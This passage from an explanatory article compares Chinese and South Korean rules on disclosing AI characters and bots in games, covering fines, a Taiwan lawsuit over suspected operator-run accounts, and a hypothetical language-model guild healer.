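It can also be unclear which company has to comply. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final rules do not make clear enough who is regulated, and they propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction would help a studio that rents its language model from another company, because the studio controls the character's name and the chat window, but the supplier may know more about what statements the model is likely to produce about itself.

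Where existing laws set no penalty, authorities can warn a provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to roughly $14,000). The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. A large publisher could easily afford these fines, so the power to stop the service is the more serious threat. App stores must also check a provider's safety assessment and can refuse or remove an app that breaks the rules.

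Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the Cyberspace Administration had asked for comments on further draft rules, for "digital virtual humans". These would cover AI presented through a virtual body, which sounds closer to a game character than a chatbot does.

### Disputes over bots passed off as players

No well-known mainland Chinese ruling involves a studio that passed off bots as players, though smaller disputes may have attracted little notice. A recent case in Taiwan, which has its own laws and courts, involved a related complaint.

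A player of the online game 三國志：王戰 sued its operator after spending NT$38,080, or roughly $1,200. He had become suspicious of one account during a battle in December 2025. He said the account came under constant attack for half an hour, used up virtual resources worth about NT$8,000 and made an expensive repair around 20 times, recovering within seconds each time. He believed the company was running the account with unlimited resources to make players spend more. He also complained that similar accounts had taken the top places in a promoted NT$2 million event, and that real players couldn't catch up however much they paid.

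The Taichung District Court (2026) dismissed his claim after a hearing on May 8, 2026, and ordered him to pay the costs. He had alleged an insider account, which either an employee or a bot could have operated, so the case was not only about undisclosed software.

Such a complaint is hard to prove from inside the game. An account that never runs out of resources could belong to the company, a cheater or a very rich player. Skillz could show what Papaya had done because it obtained internal documents through its lawsuit, but a player with $1,200 at stake is much less likely to get such documents. He would have less to prove if the operator had to identify its own accounts, but neither set of mainland rules clearly requires this for an account that an employee controls.

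### South Korea's notice duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 31 imposes three duties on companies, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. First, a company must tell users in advance if its product runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, the Act's category for uses with serious consequences for people. Second, it must label what generative AI produces. Third, it must clearly identify AI-made sounds, images or videos that are hard to distinguish from reality, though it can do this less intrusively in artistic works.

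A company can fulfil the first duty in its terms of service, although the European Commission doesn't accept those as the only notice. The second duty applies separately to the AI's output, so a game company must label that too. The label can be machine-readable if the company also notifies users at least once in text or speech.

The Ministry of Science and ICT released revised guidelines on these duties on January 27, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations* (2026). Under the entry for "game or metaverse", if players interact with an AI character, the company should identify it as AI in the character's name or tell players when they first talk to it. If the game has AI-generated voices, the company should announce this when players start playing, for example at login.

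The login announcement has the same weakness as Fortnite's general notice about bots. Unlike a label in the character's name, it doesn't show a player whether the stranger speaking to her is a person.

Before the Act took effect, South Korea's National Assembly Research Service thought that games using generative AI would probably count as AI products, though this would depend on how much each game used AI and how much people contributed. One of its examples, reported in an earlier Shin & Kim newsletter, was a game that uses an outside model such as ChatGPT for an NPC's lines and emotional expressions. Under the Act, a studio that offers such a game is an "AI-using business operator", and a foreign studio must also comply if its game affects Korean users.

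It is less clear whether a silent match bot must be labelled. The guidelines refer broadly to AI characters, but the Act's labelling duty concerns generative AI. A trained model that only moves and shoots may not be generative in the ordinary sense, and a simple script isn't. Korean players may therefore see a label on a talking shopkeeper but not on a bot they play against.

South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for failing to notify users or for ignoring a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Cooley doesn't list missing labels separately, so a studio that disclosed its AI in the terms of service but left a character unlabelled might receive an order first, and a fine only if it disobeyed.

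The ministry is unlikely to fine anyone over a game character for now, because it has announced a grace period of at least a year during which it will generally postpone investigations and fines. The US International Trade Administration describes the exceptions as cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The entry on games may also change. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry planned to set up a task force in February 2026 to consider changes to the Act and guidelines.

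### A language-model character in guild chat

Suppose a studio adds Hana, a healer whose messages come from a language model, to the text chat of a 40-player guild in an online role-playing game. Hana helps plan raids and joins in when members talk about their day. The table applies the rules to Hana. Where the rules don't mention games or group chats, the answers only interpret their general wording.

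| | South Korea | China: labelling measures | China: human-like AI rules, if they apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must give notice? | The studio | The service provider, presumably the studio | The service provider, presumably the studio |
| In what form? | "AI" in Hana's name, or a notice in the first conversation | A label in or beside the text, or in the chat window | Any effective way of telling users that Hana is not a person |
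| How often? | Once in conversation, or permanently in the name | No set interval | No set interval for the AI notice, but more reminders for dependent users and a time reminder every two hours |
| Is there a rule for group chats? | None in the entry on games | No | No |

In South Korea, players who joined the guild later would miss an introduction made on Hana's first evening, just as Paul missed the traveller's spoken notice in the tavern. The studio could repeat the introduction for every new member, but hearing it 40 times would be tiresome for everyone else, so the name "Hana (AI)" would work better.

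If the game lets the guild's members download their chats, Korean rules require a label on the exported text itself, for instance in the document's header or the file's metadata. If the label is only in the metadata, the studio must also notify the person at least once when they download the file.

In China, the answer depends much more on what Hana talks about. If Hana only explains how to beat the next boss, it resembles the question-answering services that the human-like AI rules exclude, and the studio would mainly need to consider the labelling measures. If Hana comforts Ines about her divorce every evening, the studio would have good reason to follow both sets of rules.

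The two-hour reminder is hard to apply in a group. Ines might keep the guild chat open from 7 p.m. to midnight but exchange only a few messages with Hana. She should get reminders at about 9 and 11 if the whole evening counts as continuous use, but she may never get one if only her conversation with Hana counts.

The Chinese rules also require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword. That is simple in a private conversation, but when one guild member asks, the studio could either silence Hana for the other 39 as well or hide Hana's messages from that member alone. Hiding the messages seems more sensible, and the studio will need the same feature for guardians who want to block a character.

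A player might instead bring her own AI agent into the chat. Under the Korean Act, she would normally be a user with no duty to label the agent, and that duty would fall on the company that sold it to her. The guidelines' entry on games doesn't settle whether the company must notify only the player, who is its customer, or also the guild members who talk to her agent. China's human-like AI rules apply to whoever provides the service to the public, so they don't seem to cover a player who sends one agent to her own guild. The studio could require a tag for such agents in its own rules, as Lichess does for chess bots.
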